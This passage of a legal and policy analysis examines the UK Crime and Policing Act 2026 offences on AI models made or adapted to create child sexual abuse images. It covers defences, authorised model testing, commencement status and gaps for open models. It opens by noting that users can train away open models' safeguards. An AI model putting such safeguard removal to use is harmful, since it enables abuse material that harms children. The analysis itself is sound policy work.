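Some of the argument also applies to open language models. Developers cannot recall them either, and users can train away their safeguards. The 2026 framework uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open language model, to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get round a model's safeguards, and that more training can weaken those safeguards further.

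The evidence about harm from image models is harder to apply to language models. An abuse image is illegal and harmful as soon as someone makes it, whereas text about a pathogen does harm only if someone also obtains materials and does laboratory work. Controls on materials can interrupt those steps. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found the research on biological weapons incomplete, and they rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Those judgments date from early 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's far more capable models, and the team itself expected the risks to change as models improved.

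The image models that offenders use are also small enough to run on a home computer, whereas the NTIA expected large models to depend more often on commercial data centres. The companies that run those centres could refuse to host a dangerous model, which gives governments a way to limit the use of large open language models but not of Stable Diffusion. This control weakens as smaller language models become more capable.

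## What did UK law change?

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence covering AI models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. It does not restrict the open release of general-purpose image models. In late August 2026, four months after the Act became law, the offence was still not in force.

### The gaps in 2023

Making, possessing and sharing AI CSAM was already a crime when the IWF published its first report in 2023. But the charity pointed out that it was still legal to possess a guide to making the images, and to hold and share a model fine-tuned on abuse imagery.

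Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which was meant for so-called paedophile manuals, makes it an offence to possess "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". Its definition of abuse included making indecent photographs of children but excluded pseudo-photographs. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains that most AI images count as pseudo-photographs. A guide to making them therefore fell outside the offence, as did a guide to making prohibited images, such as drawings.

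The law banned abuse images but not the tools for making them, which left a gap for AI models. The government considered it lawful to possess a model even if its maker had trained it on abuse images.

MPs and peers tried to change the law before the 2024 election through amendments to the Criminal Justice Bill and the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Both bills lapsed when Parliament dissolved in May. The IWF published its second study in July, shortly after the election, and asked the new government to legislate on guides and models.

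### From announcement to Act

The Home Office announced in February 2025 that it would make such models illegal and introduced the Crime and Policing Bill later that month. The bill became law when it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection.

The government took much of its published evidence for the new offences from the IWF. In the factsheet, it cited two guides that the charity found in 2023, one on producing abuse images with a mainstream model and one on training models with existing abuse images. It also cited the webpage linking to fine-tuned models of 128 named victims.

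The larger numbers in the factsheet are less relevant because they count finished material and do not show how much of it came from the kind of model that the Act bans. The government cited more than 15,000 AI images and videos that the IWF assessed in 2024 and 2025, and a 26,385% rise in AI abuse videos. The percentage is so high because the IWF had assessed only 13 such videos in 2024. The government also said that offenders make "significant profits" by selling the banned models, but gave no source.

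### The offence

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which applies in England and Wales. Parallel sections cover Northern Ireland and Scotland. Section 46A makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

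The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The offence can therefore apply to a file of model weights or to a website that makes pictures for customers. Because of the word "facilitating", it can also apply to a file that produces nothing by itself but helps another model produce abuse images.

CSA images are, broadly, the photographs, pseudo-photographs and prohibited images that the law already bans. The Scottish definition leaves out prohibited images, a difference the factsheet does not mention. A model adapted to produce only cartoons of abuse could therefore be a CSA image-generator in England but not in Scotland.

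The Act provides several defences, and the defendant has to prove them:

- Someone who possesses a CSA image-generator has a defence if another person sent it without being asked and the recipient did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- Someone who possesses or supplies one has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. This defence is not open to a person who makes or adapts one, presumably because people who build something for a purpose know what the purpose is.
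- Anyone has a defence if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
- The intelligence agencies and Ofcom have defences for carrying out their official functions.

Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) notes that the offence applies to companies as well as individuals. If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is guilty too. The offence also covers acts abroad by UK nationals and by companies formed under UK law, so a British company could not avoid liability by training a model overseas.

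Internet services have separate protection. A company that only transmits users' data, or stores it briefly for that purpose, does not commit the offence. A host that stores a file for a user is also protected if it did not know the file was a CSA image-generator and promptly removes it, or disables access, once it knows. This is more lenient than the rule for individuals, who must show that they had no cause to suspect what the file was.

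Section 77 makes it a separate offence to run, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years.

### Guides to making the images

Section 75 widens the offence of possessing a paedophile manual to cover advice on "creating CSA images". It removes the exclusion of pseudo-photographs and adds prohibited images. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years.

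These changes clearly cover guides to making abuse images with an existing model, but it is slightly less certain that they cover guides to building a model. The Scottish section expressly covers advice on committing the new CSA image-generator offence, but the section for England, Wales and Northern Ireland does not name that offence. A prosecutor there could argue that advice on training a model to produce abuse images is advice on creating those images. That argument should succeed against a guide like the one the IWF found in May 2023, which explained how to use existing abuse images to create new ones.

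### Authorised testing

Developers who test whether a model can produce abuse images may commit a crime if it produces one. Stability AI, for example, tested its models with requests for adult content instead.

The Crime and Policing Bill originally allowed ministers to authorise testing only for investigating CSA image-generators. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed a broader power that also covers ordinary models and extends to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). The government told the Lords that testing would help companies to "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

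The power does not protect anyone until ministers use it. Under the procedure described in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, ministers first draft regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on devolved matters. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers without a further vote. The regulations may set conditions, charge fees and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The scheme lets developers test lawfully but does not require them to test.

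### How the wording applies to four cases

A model is a CSA image-generator if someone "made or adapted" it for use in creating abuse images. Courts will have to settle exactly what that means, but the wording is already fairly clear in some cases.

A company that openly releases a general base model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably does not commit the offence. Offenders can use the model to make abuse images, but its developers made it to produce pictures of all kinds. The government's memorandum distinguishes purpose from possible use by allowing tests both of whether someone made or adapted a technology to create illegal material and of whether people could use it that way. If a developer accidentally included abuse images in the training data, that would not change the model's purpose.

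A prosecutor might reply that the Act does not require abuse imagery to be a model's only or main purpose. That could matter if a developer deliberately catered to offenders as well as other customers. But knowing that some users will misuse a model is different from making it for them. The same reasoning would probably protect a closed general-purpose service such as Grok, even if its safeguards were weak.

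The offence most clearly covers a model that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images to make more of them. The person who trains it commits the offence by adapting it, anyone who knowingly downloads it by possessing it, and anyone who passes it on by supplying it. Police could bring a charge even if they found no images. The Act does not require the training data to include abuse images, so a model trained on ordinary photographs of a particular child would also qualify if its maker adapted it to produce abuse images of that child. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove what someone trained the model on, and could instead point to its name, its instructions or the forum where people shared it.

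Models fine-tuned on adult pornography probably fall outside the offence, since their makers adapted them for a different purpose. Thorn found that offenders usually used such models, which limits what the Act can achieve. The limited metadata from the IWF's 2024 snapshot study also suggests that offenders make much of their material with models that will remain lawful to own.

A model-sharing site that unknowingly hosts a CSA image-generator uploaded by a user does not commit the offence. The Act does not require the site to search for such files. If the site learns from the IWF or the police that it is hosting one, it must remove the file promptly to keep its protection. The Act does not define "promptly", and a vague complaint might not be enough to give the site this knowledge. The protection does not cover files that the site's own staff upload. The Act does not let the IWF order removal,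 but it gives the site a strong reason to act on a credible notice.

A charity that tests models has less certain legal protection. If it holds a CSA image-generator, it could argue that it does so to prevent or investigate crime, but it would have to prove this in court. That defence applies only to the CSA image-generator offence, not to any abuse images the test produces. Even a general base model, which the charity may lawfully possess, could produce an illegal image during a test. Authorisation under the testing regulations would protect the charity more firmly, as long as it kept to the conditions.

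### The government's assurance to developers

The Act contains no exemption for AI developers, who are protected only by the definition of a CSA image-generator. The government states in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and this should be true of companies that make general-purpose models. But a company that built a model for abuse imagery would be guilty, and its directors could be too.

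The Act treats nudification tools, which make fake intimate images of people, differently from CSA image generators. The test in section 99 is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for that use. A developer has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown, so its safeguards can decide the case. The CSA image-generator offence has no such defence because those tools have no lawful use to preserve, and it puts no direct pressure on developers of general models to add safeguards.

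### What is in force

*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published by the law firm DWF in July, explains that only certain provisions of the Act started on 29 June and that further regulations would follow. Some accounts gave a single starting date for the whole Act. In *Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes into force June 29* (2026), another law firm, Gordons, told clients that the Act would come into force at the end of June.

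Section 255 of the Act sets out who decides when each part starts. In late August, the official legislation.gov.uk still marked the CSA image-generator and manuals offences as "prospective", although it had recorded the June regulations for other sections.

| Section | Subject | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | CSA image-generators, England and Wales | Not in force; needs regulations from the Secretary of State |
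| 73 | CSA image-generators, Northern Ireland | Not in force; needs an order from the Department of Justice there |
| 74 and 76 | CSA image-generators and manuals, Scotland | Not in force; need regulations from the Scottish Ministers |
| 75 | Manuals, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Not in force; needs regulations from the Secretary of State |
| 77 | Facilitating child sexual abuse online | Not in force; needs regulations from the Secretary of State |
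| 84 | Scanning devices for abuse images at the border | In force since 29 April |
| 99 | Generators of fake intimate images | In force since 29 June |

Ministers have since brought other parts of the Act into force. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives 6 November as the start date for new pornography offences. Powell's *MOJ circular*, published on 9 November, summarises a ministry circular that covers sections 104, 105, 107 and 137. The ministry circular omits section 72, but this is only weak evidence that the section 72 offence was still not in force, because the Home Office led on that offence and could have announced it separately.

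Prosecutors cannot use section 46A for conduct before it came into force. But if the courts treat possession as continuing, as the Ministry of Justice does in its pornography guidance, someone who already has a CSA image-generator would commit the offence by keeping it after that date. In the meantime, police can still bring charges over the images themselves.

### No general duty to assess models

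Parliament did not require developers to assess an image model before releasing it openly. The nearest proposal was an amendment from the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron and three colleagues, printed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* amendment papers, but the final Act does not include it. The proposed section 46D would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use their services to create CSA images. Providers regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and agree steps to reduce it.

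Even this amendment would have worked better for closed services than for open models. It applied to the provider of an "online service", and a company that only publishes weights for download is not obviously providing one when someone later runs the model at home. In 2023 the IWF had proposed oversight before release, which would have covered open models too.

The Act lets ministers regulate AI chatbots through the Online Safety Act, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. Rules for chatbots could affect services such as Grok but would do little about image models that people run on their own computers.

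In October 2026, the IWF reported that it had counted more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and it urged the European Union to act. Pandey reported renewed calls for stronger AI safeguards and regulation. In Britain, a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
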